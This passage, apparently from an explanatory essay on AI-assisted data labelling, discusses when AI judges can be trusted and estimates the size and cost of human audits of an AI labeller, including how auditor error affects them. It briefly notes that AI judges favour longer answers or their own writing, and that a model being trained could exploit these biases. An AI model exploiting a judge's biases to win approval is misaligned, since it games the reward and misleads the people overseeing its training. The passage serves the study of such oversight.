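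The researchers could detect this because programming and logic puzzles have answers that a computer can verify. Developers most want AI labellers for work that has no such answers, and for that work people have to provide the sample. A high average score isn't enough either. Zhang and colleagues note that AI judges can favour longer answers or their own writing, and that a model could exploit these biases. They would count an AI checker's approval as evidence only if there is a known limit on how often the checker passes false claims, whatever the model being checked does.

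*Skywork-Reward-V2* did not test fully automatic labelling at scale with the strongest reasoning models of the time because it was too expensive, so its evidence for human guidance may become dated. Better models may narrow the gap between 75 and 83, but a developer would need human labels to discover that it had closed.

A human audit of an AI labeller can be small. If the labeller is wrong 5% of the time, about 456 randomly chosen labels are enough to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. Auditing comparisons of long replies, with three people checking each, would cost about $3,200, whether the labeller had produced ten thousand labels or ten million. Auditing work like that in Patwardhan and colleagues' study, where one check takes an expert 109 minutes, would cost about $83,000 at $100 an hour, even with only one expert per item. The developer would also have to repeat the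 audit as training changed the kind of answers the model gave.

These sums assume that the auditors are always right. Suppose instead that each label is a yes or no, and that auditors are wrong 10% of the time, independently of the AI. They would disagree with it on about 64 of the 456 labels, and in 43 of those cases the mistake would be the auditor's. About two more labels would be wrong but pass the audit, because the auditor made the same mistake as the AI.
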